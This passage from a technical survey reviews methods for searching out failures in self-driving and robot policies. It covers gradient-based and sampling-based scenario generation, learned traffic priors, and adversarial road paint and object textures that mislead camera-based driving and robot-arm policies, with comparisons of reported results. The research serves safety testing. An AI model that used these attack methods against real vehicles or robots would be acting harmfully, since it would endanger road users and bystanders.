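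The intersection routes give better evidence because KING did not produce them. Fine-tuning on regular data slightly raised the crash rate on these routes, while adding KING's scenarios cut it by more than half. Fine-tuning on KING's scenarios alone led to the fewest crashes, but the policy completed less of its routes. A harder test would be to run a new search against the fine-tuned policy, since replaying the old attacks can only show that it avoids those attacks.

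### Crashes that the direct path misses

*AdvSim*, the black-box method from Wang et al. (2021), includes an example in which changing a bus's motion makes the self-driving car hit a crossing pedestrian. The bus affects the distance between the car and the pedestrian only through the car's reaction. The derivative of that distance with respect to the bus's actions is therefore zero along the direct path, so a search like KING's gets no gradient for moving the bus. The full gradient may not help either if the bus causes the crash by hiding the pedestrian, because the pedestrian disappears abruptly from the laser scan.

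AdvSim needs no gradient, so it can still find such crashes. To move a vehicle, it deletes the vehicle's points from the recorded laser scan, fills in the background behind them, and inserts simulated points at the new position. It then removes any points that the moved vehicle would block from the laser's view. The search can change the vehicle's acceleration and curvature, and also its starting position, heading and speed within set limits.

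AdvSim also deals with unavoidable crashes before the search rather than after it. It excludes any attacking trajectory that would hit the human driver's recorded path, so at least one safe path remains. However, this also rules out attacks that block the human's path but leave room for a different maneuver.

### Searching within a learned traffic model

KING's bicycle model keeps each car's motion physically plausible, but the driving can still be unrealistic. An attacking car can brake for no reason or weave between lanes as long as it stays on the road. Rempe, Philion and colleagues address this in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* with STRIVE, which searches the latent codes of a traffic model trained on real driving. Each car has its own code. A neural network decodes all the codes together into accelerations, which a bicycle model turns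 into trajectories.

STRIVE treats the tested planner as a black box, so it represents the tested car's motion with a latent code, as it does for the other cars, to compute gradients. In each iteration, the real planner drives through the current scenario, and STRIVE adjusts the code until the decoded trajectory matches the real one. This proxy then replaces the planner in the backward pass. Because the decoder models interactions between cars, the proxy can react when another car moves. STRIVE therefore estimates the indirect path from how recorded drivers behave, while KING omits it.

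STRIVE's failure objective is a weighted sum of squared distances between the tested car and every other car at every moment. Most of the weight is on the closest encounter, so STRIVE doesn't have to choose an attacker in advance. Other terms keep the latent codes probable and close to those of the original scene, and keep the other cars from hitting each other or leaving the road.

Penalties on improbable behavior work against the search, because the recorded traffic contains no collisions. Rempe and colleagues found it difficult to produce a crash when the penalty was strong, so they relax it for whichever car is closest to colliding. The traffic model therefore constrains the car that causes the crash less than it constrains the others.

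STRIVE optimized six seconds of motion in each of fewer than 500 scenes that looked promising. A rule-based planner that reacted to traffic crashed in 27.4% of the optimized scenes, compared with 1.2% of the originals. A second search found a way to avoid 86.8% of these crashes. At the end of the attack, the planner's proxy was 1.23 m from the real planner's position. Generating a scenario with ten vehicles took six to seven minutes.

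The 27.4% can't be set against KING's 82.5%, since the planners, scenes and run lengths all differ. Rempe and colleagues did, however, compare STRIVE with a gradient search that optimizes one preselected car's acceleration through a bicycle model. The tested car replayed its recorded trajectory, and the figures cover only scenes in which both methods caused a crash:

| | Bicycle model only | STRIVE |
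|---|---|---|
| Attacking car's acceleration | 2.00 m/s² | 0.98 m/s² |
| Attacking car leaves the drivable area | 16.5% | 10.8% |
| Distance to the most similar recorded trajectory | 0.97 m | 0.72 m |
| Crashes with a known way to avoid them | 73.4% | 83.5% |

The learned model made the attacks gentler and more often avoidable. Rempe and colleagues left out the reactive planner because the bicycle-model search would have needed finite differences, which were about 40 times slower. The comparison with a reactive policy is therefore still missing, though KING's results suggest that the direct path would have been a workable alternative.

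The crashes also exposed a design flaw in the rule-based planner, its inability to change lanes. For most head-on and rear-end attacks, none of the settings that Rempe and colleagues tried avoided the crash. Tuning the planner on the attacks lowered its crash rate on held-out attacks from 68.6% to 51.4% but raised it in regular traffic from 4.6% to 6.0%. Adding a separate set of parameters for dangerous situations lowered the crash rate on attacks to 54.3% without raising the rate in regular traffic.

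### Guiding a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates traffic by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps, until realistic actions or trajectories remain. A tester can steer this process with gradients. At each step, the program computes the motion that the partly denoised actions would produce and evaluates a loss, such as the distance between an attacking car and the tested car. It then shifts the actions against the gradient of that loss, and the next denoising step moves them back toward realistic driving. The tester can use the same model for many different attacks without retraining it.

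Steering requires a differentiable cost function, though, and guides the model only toward what that function measures. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* tests SceneControl, a guided diffusion model that arranges cars at the start of a scene. The guidance steered it to place the attacking car within 10 m of the tested car, with a destination close to the tested car's. Across twelve combinations of driving policies, 9.07% of SceneControl's runs ended in a collision, compared with 4.20% for AdvScene, the paper's own generator.

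But only 0.87% of SceneControl's runs and 0.97% of AdvScene's ended in a collision that was the tested car's fault, a difference well within the statistical error. SceneControl mostly produced crashes in which other cars hit the tested car. (The fault rule is crude. It blames the tested car for any impact on its front edge while it is moving, even if another car has just cut in and braked.)

Guided diffusion is also slow, especially because denoising restarts whenever the cars replan. *RiskFlow* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this work by using a network that turns noise into a complete set of actions in a single pass. It then adjusts the actions of a few selected cars with thirty gradient steps through a differentiable model of vehicle motion. This last stage resembles KING's method, but it starts from the output of a traffic model and repeats every half second.

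Li and colleagues compared RiskFlow with STRIVE and three guided diffusion models, CTG, CTG++ and CCDiff, on 100 scenes. They report collisions as a relative score, but the raw rates they give for RiskFlow allow a conversion back to percentages. With five controlled cars, the results were:

| Method | Scenes with a collision | Realism score (1 is best) | Time per scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 53% | 0.32 | not reported |
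| CCDiff | 46% | 0.54 | 3.75 min |
| CTG++ | 44% | 0.62 | 18.16 min |
| CTG | 42% | 0.64 | 1.66 min |
| RiskFlow | 46% | 0.74 | 0.81 min |

RiskFlow is clearly faster, and its traffic stays closer to the recordings. The collision rates are hard to interpret as attacks on a policy, because they count crashes between any two cars and Li and colleagues name no policy under test. Without guidance, RiskFlow's network caused collisions in 49% of the scenes, compared with 46% for the complete method. Adding only the adversarial guidance lowered the rate to 45%, and it lowered the rate for every number of controlled cars they tried. Many of the collisions therefore probably come from the traffic model itself rather than from the search.

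The realism score is biased against attacks. Two of its four components measure how far the cars end up from their recorded trajectories, so an attack lowers the score by changing what happens, even if the driving looks perfectly human.

### Direct gradients, guided diffusion and no gradients

*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang et al., 2026) compares several generators on 1,000 scenes from each of two driving datasets, Waymo's and nuPlan. The comparison omits KING but includes ReGentS, a closely related direct gradient search from 2024. It also includes SAFE-SIM, a guided diffusion model, and ADV-BMT, which generates traffic backward in time. SaFeR's own method uses no gradients during the search. A traffic model ranks 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate by probability, and the attacking car takes whichever of the 20 most probable brings it closest to the tested car. A separate network rejects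 choices that would make a crash unavoidable.

In the table, the avoidable share is how often a reactive planner found a solution. The last column measures how much the distribution of the attacking car's speeds differs from that in the recordings, with zero meaning the two are identical. Each cell gives the Waymo figure first, then the nuPlan figure.

| Method | Crashes | Avoidable | Difference in speeds |
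|---|---|---|---|
| ReGentS (direct gradients) | 73.3% / 61.7% | 51.0% / 53.4% | 0.259 / 0.291 |
| SAFE-SIM (guided diffusion) | 61.6% / 74.9% | 54.9% / 61.5% | 0.197 / 0.201 |
| ADV-BMT (reverse generation) | 91.5% / 87.7% | 32.4% / 31.0% | 0.251 / 0.287 |
| SaFeR (ranked choices) | 76.1% / 75.7% | 86.5% / 80.1% | 0.161 / 0.179 |

Direct gradients caused more crashes than guided diffusion on Waymo's scenes but fewer on nuPlan's. Guided diffusion produced more realistic scenarios on both datasets. ADV-BMT had by far the highest crash rate, but the planner could avoid only about a third of its attacks, so crash rate is a poor measure of how good a test is.

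The crash rates come from tests in which the tested car replays its recording and can't react. The gradient through the indirect path is then zero, so the direct path gives the complete gradient. The table therefore doesn't show how ReGentS would do against a policy that brakes or swerves, which KING's experiment covers.

SaFeR's high share of avoidable crashes comes mostly from its rejection network. When Cui and colleagues removed that network, the share fell from 86.5% to 52.7%, about the same as for ReGentS and SAFE-SIM. The attacking car's speeds stayed realistic, so human-like driving alone does not ensure that the tested car can avoid a crash. The comparison with ReGentS and SAFE-SIM favors SaFeR somewhat, because its rejection network was trained partly on runs with the same planner later used to judge whether a crash was avoidable.

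### What a learned prior adds and removes

STRIVE, RiskFlow and SaFeR all keep an explicit model of vehicle motion, but a learned component replaces the free choice of throttle and steering. The search can therefore no longer choose from every action the car could physically perform, but the attacks look more like ordinary driving, and surrounding vehicles can adapt to the attacking car instead of following their old routes.

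The loss is greatest for rare behavior, which is what a search for crashes is meant to find. SaFeR caused crashes in 20.3% of Waymo's scenes when it could choose from only the 10 most probable actions, and in 76.1% when it could choose from 20. Allowing 50 actions raised the rate only to 79.4% but tripled the difference in speeds. A tester who finds no crashes with a strict prior has learned little about the policy, because the prior may have excluded the dangerous situations. A drunk driver or a car with failed brakes, for example, may never appear in the training data.

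A learned prior also makes the gradient harder to interpret. KING takes derivatives with respect to the throttle or steering of a particular car at a particular moment, while STRIVE takes them with respect to latent codes that have no physical unit. A tester can still get a physical explanation from STRIVE's finished scenario, which contains every car's accelerations and turning rates, by replaying these through the bicycle model and differentiating the outcome with respect to them.

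## Searching for changes in what the policy sees

KING could attack a policy that uses cameras and a laser scanner by following only the direct gradient path, which bypasses the sensors. But paint on the road affects a car only through its camera, so every term of the gradient contains ∂R/∂φ, the effect of the scenario parameters on the image. The tester therefore needs a differentiable renderer as well as a differentiable policy.

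### Edges and occlusion

For each pixel, a renderer finds the nearest surface along the line of sight, then combines that surface's color with the lighting. The second step consists mostly of products and sums, so derivatives with respect to colors and lighting are easy to compute, but finding the surface is hard to differentiate.

Suppose a white stripe (brightness 1) lies on dark asphalt (brightness 0.2), and the renderer sets each pixel's brightness to that of whichever surface is at its center. As the stripe's edge moves across a pixel, the brightness stays at 0.2 until the edge reaches the center, then jumps to 1. The derivative is zero on both sides of the jump, as it was for the yes-or-no failure objective. Occlusion causes the same problem. A pedestrian hidden behind a van does not affect any pixel, so the gradient does not show that moving the van would reveal them.

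Differentiable renderers soften both choices. If the pixel's brightness depends on how much of it the stripe covers, 30% coverage gives 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, and moving the edge by a tenth of a pixel raises that to 0.52. For occlusion, the renderer can treat the front surface as slightly transparent:

pixel color = α·(front color) + (1 − α)·(back color)

A tenth of the gradient reaches the surface behind when the opacity α is 0.9, and none does when α = 1. Too much softening produces images that no real camera would record, and a policy may fail on them for irrelevant reasons.

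Game engines such as Unreal, on which CARLA is built, provide no such derivatives. In *UNDREAM*, Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025) work around this by pairing Unreal with the differentiable renderer Mitsuba. Unreal produces the image that a vision network processes. Mitsuba, which holds a copy of the object in the same position, carries the gradient from the image back to the object's texture. The updated texture then goes into Unreal for the next round. When they optimized a sphere's texture this way, only the side facing the camera changed much, because the hidden side had no gradient.

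### One wrong frame or a failed run

Phute and colleagues reduced an object detector's precision score on a set of images from 100% to 6.9%. No policy was driving, so the result doesn't show whether a car would crash.

A wrong output on one frame often does little harm. In the bicycle-model example, a steering error of one degree in a single time step moves the car only 12 cm sideways over two seconds. An error that lasts the full two seconds moves it about 1.2 m, which is enough to leave a lane. But the policy keeps receiving new images and normally steers back. To cause a closed-loop failure, the change has to mislead the policy from many viewpoints, including those the car reaches only after it starts to drift.

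Safety requirements concern what the vehicle does, so a safety analyst needs closed-loop failures as evidence. Counting the frames where the policy's output is wrong can overstate the danger, because the policy may recover, or understate it, because small errors can add up.

### Painting shapes onto recorded video

In *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020) edited CARLA's video so they didn't have to differentiate its renderer. They attacked a neural network, supplied with CARLA, that steers from camera images. The scenario parameters described up to five rectangles painted on the road, with seven numbers per rectangle for its width, length, offset, rotation and color.

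For each stretch of road, they first recorded drives without any paint. They then did calibration runs with known patterns to find where each point on the road appears in each frame and how colors change on camera. A program could then paste the rectangles into the recorded frames without running CARLA. Later rectangles cover earlier ones, and pixels on a rectangle's edge are partly covered.

This scheme computes exact derivatives for colors but approximates them for shapes. For each shape parameter, the program draws the frame with a slightly smaller and a slightly larger value, then multiplies the difference between the two images by the steering network's gradient for each pixel. It uses finite differences only for the drawing step, so it needs no extra runs of the network.

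The search maximizes the change in steering over the recorded frames, which show only the views along the normal route. When the car swerves, its camera views the road from other positions, and the policy steers back. Yang and colleagues therefore recorded two more drives, one with random deviations to the left and one to the right. They optimized the paint to push the car right using the normal drive and the one that deviated right, and to push it left using the normal drive and the one that deviated left. They kept whichever result changed the steering more. With five rectangles, using three drives instead of one raised the average infraction penalty from 4.17 to 6.65. Adding more drives gave no consistent benefit.

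They evaluated the paint in closed loop on 40 stretches of road and compared it with Bayesian optimization using the same steering objective. The penalty score assigns 2 points for leaving the lane, 6 for hitting a car or a fixed object, and 9 for hitting a pedestrian.

| Rectangles | Parameters | Path deviation, Bayesian | Path deviation, gradient | Penalty, Bayesian | Penalty, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
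| 1 | 7 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 4.30 | 5.20 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.93 | 1.14 | 4.53 | 6.04 |
| 5 | 35 | 0.84 | 1.33 | 4.73 | 6.65 |

Bayesian optimization ran CARLA 1,000 times per stretch of road and took 7 to 25 hours. The gradient method ran it 61 times, almost all for calibration, and took at most 2.5 hours. The gradient method's advantage was small with one rectangle and grew with the number of parameters, while Bayesian optimization hardly benefited from the extra rectangles. The paint also caused infractions in rain and at sunset, although the search used only clear noon weather.

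The gradient is rough because it includes how the paint affects steering but not how steering affects later images, an effect the extra drives only approximate. It was still good enough to find failures, which the CARLA runs confirmed.

### Rebuilding the scene as a radiance field

Abeysirigoonawardena, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Transferable Adversarial Simulation Scenarios for Self-Driving via Neural Rendering*, put the renderer inside the rollout, so the car's steering determines the next image. They reconstructed each scene as a neural radiance field, a learned function that gives a density and a color for every point in space. Training it requires only photographs with known camera positions. To render a pixel, the program follows a ray through the scene and adds up the colors along it, weighting each by the density at that point and by how much the points in front block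 it. The scene is like colored fog, so it has no perfectly hard edges.

Researchers inserted small cars and fire hydrants, each modeled as a separate radiance field, and searched for colors that would make the tested car leave its path. The hydrant alone had about five million color values, too many for Bayesian optimization. Ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory on long rollouts, so they used the adjoint method, which here carries only three numbers between time steps (the derivatives for the car's position and heading) and recomputes the images during the backward pass.

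They also leave out the part of the gradient that captures how the policy responds to its new viewpoint, because including it made the objective too jagged to optimize. The remaining gradient captures how the colors change the steering at each step and where that steering takes the car. Like KING's direct path, it is useful for searching but not for measuring sensitivity.

The real-world test used a small robot car on an indoor track, with the texture on a flat square at one corner. In the "green screen" version, a computer inserted the texture into the camera feed, and in the other version, a monitor beside the track displayed it. The table gives the car's total distance from the intended path, averaged over five attacks.

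| | Normal driving | Random texture | Optimized texture, in the reconstruction | Optimized texture, in the target environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, straight | 1,166 | 1,193 | 2,347 | 1,702 |
| CARLA, right turn | 1,315 | 1,476 | 4,105 | 2,101 |
| CARLA, left turn | 1,448 | 1,158 | 4,125 | 2,240 |
| Real car, green screen | 48 | 46 | 157 | 248 |
| Real car, monitor | 48 | 47 | 157 | 76 |

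In CARLA, the attacks were much weaker outside the reconstruction but still increased the error by 46% to 60%. The green-screen result is strong, but the texture never passed through a real lens. The monitor test is the only fully physical one, and its evidence is weak. The standard deviation was 48 over five attacks, so the average of 76 has a standard error of about 21, and the increase over the random texture could be due to chance. However, the car sometimes left the track, which it never did with random textures.

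Moving the objects was much harder than recoloring them because the objective was extremely jagged as a function of position. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues therefore tried five random placements and refined each with ten gradient steps. When only colors varied, an ordinary differentiable rasterizer produced broadly similar attacks in CARLA, so the fog-like scene may not be essential for texture attacks.

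Retraining the policy on the attacks removed some of its weaknesses but not all. Its error returned to roughly normal on the same attacks. A new search, over both positions and colors, was then run against a policy that had trained on the color attacks and on randomly placed objects. This search still raised the error in CARLA from 1,648 to 2,707 on the right turn, though it had no effect on the straight road.

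### Scenes that raise the cost of control

Many robots use a neural network only to interpret images. Model predictive control then chooses their motion by repeatedly solving an optimization problem for the next few actions. Agarwal and Chinchali (2022), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control*, point out that many pixel changes disturb the network without harming control. They therefore differentiated the control objective, which penalizes effort and departures from the planned path.

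The renderer was a neural network (the decoder of a variational autoencoder) that turns a latent code into an image. The search changed the code to raise the control cost, while penalizing distance from the original scene. Because the decoder is a smooth function, the search could move objects as well as recolor them. For a robot arm picking up a ball, it moved obstacles closer to the ball and shrank the ball. For an aircraft following a runway's center line, it blurred the line as fog would.

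Agarwal and Chinchali then retrained the networks on these scenes and compared them with networks trained on random changes in blur, brightness and contrast. On unfamiliar test scenes, the retrained networks had a control cost 29% lower for the arm and 36% lower for the aircraft. The unfamiliar aircraft scenes were at night, however, and the decoder had trained on night images, so the search could generate night-like scenes, which gave it an advantage over the random changes.

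This method comes closer to measuring harm than a single-frame attack does, because its objective covers several control steps. But those steps are all planned from one image, so the method doesn't test the full loop. A robot that took a new image after the first step might detect the mistake.

### Gaussian splatting and robot policies since 2025

Gaussian splatting represents a scene as many soft, colored ellipsoids, which render much faster than a radiance field. *REAP*, a 2026 system for automated parking, describes simulators for robot arms and legged robots that combine splatting with physics engines, and *DecoupleGS* (2026) uses splatting for interactive closed-loop tests of driving policies. Evidence about attacks on such scenes is more limited, as *ComplicitSplat* (2025) tests its attack on views of vehicles and stop signs but doesn't measure the effect on driving.

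Closed-loop evidence is better for vision-language-action policies, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. *UniTexture* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) optimized the texture of a plate or a bowl to add an upward bias to a robot arm's commands. The differentiable renderer's lighting and materials were first matched to the simulator's, so that the search would not exploit rendering errors. Average task success fell from 90.0% to 48.4%. Errors in individual actions predicted failure poorly. The shift below is the average change in the upward command, in hundredths of its maximum.

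| Policy and task set | Object | Upward shift | Success, normal | Success, random noise texture | Success, optimized texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, Spatial | plate | 10.6 | 99% | 97% | 33% |
| π0.5, Spatial | bowl | 17.9 | 99% | 98% | 40% |
| π0.5, Goal | plate | 6.6 | 97% | 97% | 77% |
| OpenVLA, Spatial | bowl | −2.4 | 84% | 53% | 25% |

On the Goal tasks, π0.5 usually succeeded despite a steady push in the wrong direction. OpenVLA failed most often with the bowl, although its commands shifted slightly downward and the search was optimizing for an upward shift. About half of the drop in success also occurred with random noise, so OpenVLA is fragile to any unusual bowl. In another test, π0.5 succeeded 91% of the time with a texture optimized to push it downward, probably because the arm has to move down to grasp objects anyway.

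Dai and colleagues used the same differentiable renderer for the search and the evaluation. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RefCloth*, instead evaluated a patterned tablecloth in the simulator's own renderer. Switching renderers changed the policy's internal features by 9% to 26%, even with a plain cloth. If the search compares a patterned cloth in one renderer with a plain cloth in the other, it partly optimizes the difference between renderers. Drawing both cloths in the differentiable renderer increased the attack's effect on π0.5 from 31 to 44 percentage points.

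They optimized the cloth's pattern on a variant of OpenVLA and applied it unchanged to π0.5. π0.5 succeeded in 94% of runs without a cloth, 93% with a plain one, 86% with random patterns and 49% with the optimized pattern. In some failures, the robot put the wrong item in the basket. On one set of tasks, they varied which camera images contained the pattern. Success was 88% when it appeared only in the fixed camera's image, 75% when it appeared only in the wrist camera's, and 34% when it appeared in both, so testing each camera separately would have missed most of the drop.

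These tablecloth results come entirely from simulation. In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested a similar attack on a real robot arm with a camera on its wrist. They searched for textures using short rollouts, because the arm's movements determine whether the object stays in view. A texture optimized only to make the actions wrong caused failure in 15% of simulated runs, since the policy recovered once the object left view. A texture that drew the arm toward the object, and so kept it in view, caused failure in 82%.

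On the real robot, printed objects with the second kind of texture made the arm miss its target in 60% to 77% of trials, compared with 81% to 85% in simulation. Lee and colleagues report no real-world trials with plain objects, so some of those misses may have had causes other than the texture. But the arm moved to the patterned object instead of its target in 50% to 73% of trials, which is hard to explain as ordinary error.

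## Sampling many failures instead of one

Most of the searches above return one failure each. An engineer who repairs only that one may leave a more likely failure in place. Suppose a sideways push of strength s hits a walking robot, which falls to the right if s is above 5 and to the left if s is below −4. Pushes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The failure objective J is 10 times how far the push is past the nearer limit, so it is negative while the robot stays up. A gradient search that starts at s = 1 increases the push until the robot falls at 5. It misses the falls to the left, which are about 110 times as likely.

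Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, showed that gradient search can make a design look safer than it is. They optimized designs against the failures that each method predicted, then tested the designs on 100,000 random scenarios. For a drone formation and a power grid, the optimized design handled every failure that gradient search had predicted, but the random scenarios contained a long tail of other failures. Sampling from a distribution of failures predicted the worst cases accurately, both with and without gradients. The better coverage therefore came from sampling, and gradients mainly affected the speed.

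### A distribution over failures

RADIUM, the later version of that method, gives each scenario φ a density that combines how likely it is with how badly the policy does:

p(φ) ∝ p₀(φ)·exp(−[J* − J(φ)]₊)

Here p₀ is the prior, J is the failure objective (higher means more dangerous) and J* is the threshold for failure. [x]₊ equals x when x is positive and eˣ − 1 when x is negative. A scenario 2 units short of failure keeps e⁻², or 14%, of its prior weight. A scenario far beyond the threshold gets at most 2.7 times its prior weight, which keeps extreme failures from outweighing likely ones. The 2023 version used eᴶ, which has no cap, so a scenario counted 22,000 times as much if its J was 10 units higher.

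The scale of J affects where the samples concentrate. In the push example, J* is 0 and the density peaks at about −4.09 and 5.07, just past the two limits. Without the factor of 10 in J, the prior would fall faster than the severity term rises, and the density would peak at −1 and 1, which are safe pushes. A tester who gets mostly safe samples may only need to rescale the objective.

A sampler explores this density with chains that each make repeated small random changes to a scenario. A chain near 5 will almost never cross the safe pushes to reach −4. Dawson and colleagues therefore use tempering, which multiplies the severity exponent by a number τ that rises from 0 to almost 1. At τ = 0, the chains sample ordinary pushes and move freely between left and right. As τ rises, they settle near the failures. With their usual settings, τ reaches 0.39 after a tenth of the rounds and 0.99 at the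 end.

Without tempering, chains that start from random pushes would mostly slide to the nearer limit, and about 31% would end up on the right, although fewer than 1% of the falls belong there. Tempering reduces this distortion because the chains can still cross in the early rounds, but it does not guarantee the right proportions. The samples are therefore better evidence of which failures exist than of how often each one happens. Dawson and Fan included tempering as an option but found that none of their problems needed it.

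### What the gradient adds to each step

The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm proposes a new scenario φ′ by combining a gradient step with random noise:

φ′ = φ + ε·∇log p(φ) + noise

The noise has variance 2ε in each parameter. While the policy is still safe, the gradient of log p is the gradient of the log prior plus τ times the gradient of J. The first term pulls toward likely scenarios and the second toward failure. The second term fades past the threshold.

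At s = 4 and τ = 1, for example, the prior contributes −4 to the gradient and the failure objective +10. With ε = 0.02, the proposal is centered on 4.12, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Without the gradient, it would be centered on 4, and the method would become random-walk Metropolis-Hastings, which RADIUM uses as its gradient-free version. The gradient makes a bigger difference when there are more parameters. With 1,280 wind parameters, a step in a random direction typically moves only about 1/36 of its length along the gradient.

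The sampler then accepts the proposal with probability

min(1, p(φ′)·q(φ|φ′) / (p(φ)·q(φ′|φ)))

where q(φ′|φ) is the density of proposing φ′ from φ. If it rejects the proposal, the chain stays where it is.

Suppose a fault in the simulator makes the derivative of J come out as 1,000 instead of 10. The proposal then lands near s = 24. Such a push essentially never happens, and the sampler would almost never propose a return from there to 4. For both reasons, the acceptance probability is practically zero, whereas plain gradient ascent would have taken the step.

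The test also protects against biased gradients, such as those at contact. As long as a scenario always yields the same gradient, the samples converge to the right distribution even if that gradient is wrong, because the acceptance formula accounts for the proposal the sampler used. A bad gradient does waste rollouts, and in the worst case the chain barely moves. A tester could therefore use the direct path or softened contact gradients here too, provided that J comes from the unaltered rollout.

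RADIUM drops this protection at the end of a run, in a stage called quenching, when it switches to ordinary gradient steps without noise or an acceptance test. Dawson and Fan found that quenching noticeably improved the final cost without making the predicted failures less diverse.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Almost any such sampler eventually reaches the right distribution, but a tester needs to know how long it takes. Dawson and colleagues give a bound for the Langevin version. Let L bound how fast the gradient of J can change, and let m measure how strongly the log prior curves downward outside a central region. If m is larger than L, the number of steps needed to come within δ of the target distribution grows roughly as d²·log(1/δ), where d is the number of scenario parameters or policy weights, whichever is larger.

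The result builds on *Sampling Can Be Faster Than Optimization* (2018), which describes a class of problems with many local optima. For these problems, the computation needed grows linearly with the number of parameters for sampling but exponentially for optimization.

In practice, the theorem gives little support for sampling when several separate failures exist, which is the case that motivates sampling. The full bound, in Dawson and Fan's appendix, includes a factor of exp(40·L·R²), which is about 2 × 10¹⁷ when L·R² is 1. A normal prior avoids this problem because it curves downward everywhere, so R can be zero. But if m also exceeds L everywhere, the prior outweighs any bump that the failure objective could add, and the failure distribution has a single peak, which plain gradient ascent could also find.

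Rigid contact breaks the smoothness assumption because the gradient can jump when bodies touch, so no finite L exists. Occlusion also breaks it for cameras, and Dawson and colleagues smoothed their renderer by blurring the scene and rounding its shapes. They concede that the assumption is hard to verify in practice.

### Alternating between failures and repairs

A repaired policy no longer fails in the old scenarios, but it may fail in new ones. KING's fine-tuning used a fixed set of attacks, whereas RADIUM keeps a population of failures and a population of policies and updates them in turn. In each round, it first samples new policy weights θ from

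p(θ) ∝ p₀(θ)·exp(−average of [J(θ, φᵢ) − J*]₊)

where the average covers the current failures φᵢ and the prior p₀ favors weights close to the original policy's. Then it samples new failures against the new policies. On the highway task, the original policy overtook aggressively, and the repaired one avoided the risky maneuver.

A second theorem in the same paper describes the distribution of policies this loop produces, which favors policies that avoid failure. Its proof assumes that a single joint distribution of policies and scenarios fits both sampling rules, but usually none does. Suppose a car can pass on the left or the right, and an obstacle can block either side. The repair rule makes a collision unlikely wherever the obstacle is, while the failure rule makes it likely whichever side the car chooses. No joint distribution can satisfy both rules, so the case for alternating between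 them rests on the experiments.

### Twelve environments

Dawson and colleagues compared five methods: RADIUM with gradients, RADIUM without gradients, gradient search that alternates between attacks and repairs, black-box reinforcement learning that looks for failures (Learning to Collide), and gradient training on a fixed set of random scenarios. All methods had the same budget of rollouts, except that the last one never updated its scenarios. They measured the repaired policy's failure rate on 1,000 new scenarios drawn from the prior, over four repetitions.

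| Task | Versions | Scenario parameters | Policy or design parameters | Rollout time with gradients, relative to without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots searching for hiders | 2 | 100 or 200 | 60 or 120 | 2.3–2.4 |
| Drone formation in wind | 2 | 1,280 | 30 or 100 | 1.1–1.7 |
| Power grid with line failures | 2 | 20 or 80 | 32 or 98 | 1.3–1.4 |
| Highway driving, with camera | 1 | 20 | 64,000 | 2.5 |
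| Intersection, with camera | 1 | 30 | 64,000 | 3.0 |
| Drone among obstacles, with camera | 2 | 12 | 84,000 | 4.5–4.7 |
| Grasping a box or mug, with camera | 2 | 4 | 266,000 | 1.1 |

On the six tasks without cameras, every gradient method had lower failure rates and costs than the black-box methods, and RADIUM with gradients did best. These tasks are the clearest evidence for using gradients, but their "policies" are planned paths and generator settings rather than learned policies.

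With cameras in the loop, plain gradient search did no better than Learning to Collide. Both versions of RADIUM achieved low failure rates, and the gradient version did better on some tasks. Dawson and colleagues suggest that occlusion made the gradients erratic and that the acceptance test rejected the resulting large steps. That is plausible, but the camera tasks also have only 4 to 30 scenario parameters, few enough for black-box search to work well, so gradients might have added little even with a perfect renderer.

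The comparison favors the gradient version in two ways. Only that version used quenching, which took up 20 or 25 rounds on the tasks without cameras, so its advantage doesn't come from the sampler alone. Equal numbers of rollouts also don't mean equal computing time. Dawson and colleagues report that gradients cut the number of iterations by up to half, but on the intersection and drone-with-camera tasks each rollout took three to nearly five times as long with gradients.

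They also tested the highway policy on a physical one-tenth-scale car. The original policy failed in 5 of 20 random scenarios (25%) and the repaired one in 1 of 20 (5%), which they describe as a fivefold improvement. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 9% to 49% for the original policy and from 0.1% to 25% for the repaired one. If both policies were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time, treating the two sets of trials as independent. The hardware trials support the direction of the improvement but provide almost no information about its size. The simulated result is much firmer, with the failure rate falling from 4.4% to 0.6% over 1,000 scenarios.

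### How many of the samples fail

RADIUM's tests measure the repaired policy, so they don't show how well the sampler finds failures in a fixed one. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) measured this directly, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method gives a scenario a random momentum, moves it through many small steps guided by the gradient, and then accepts or rejects the result. Each proposal can travel much farther than a single Langevin step.

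Their distribution also separates safe from failing rollouts more sharply. It weights each safe rollout by a narrow bell curve over its distance to failure, with a variance between 0.01 and 0.1. Even with a variance of 0.1, a rollout at a distance of 1 keeps less than 1% of its prior weight.

| Share of samples that fail | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Particle Gibbs (black-box) | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
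| Pendulum with a neural controller | 98% | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian | 78% | 17% | 0.05% |
| Lunar lander with noisy sensors | 16% | 0.02% | 0.003% |

Neighboring samples in a chain resemble each other, so 98% does not mean that almost every sample was a new kind of failure. But the gradient sampler also covered more of the space of disturbances. It found that the pendulum's controller resisted falls in one direction better than in the other. In the driving task, the black-box methods found only crashes caused by sensor noise, while the gradient sampler also found pedestrians who changed course, including some who walked into a car that had already stopped. (An engineer might reasonably not count the last kind against the policy.)

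Delecki and colleagues report that their method found failures 5 to 10 times faster than the baselines in computing time, although their table shows a factor of only 2.4 over random sampling for the lander. The lander's failures were so isolated that the researchers first ran a black-box search to choose starting points for the 30 chains.

### Estimating how rare a failure is

A regulator may want to know both how a policy fails and how often. If it fails in 1 of every 100,000 rollouts, then 100,000 random rollouts produce one failure on average, and the estimated failure rate has a typical relative error of 100%. Reducing that error to 10% takes 10 million rollouts.

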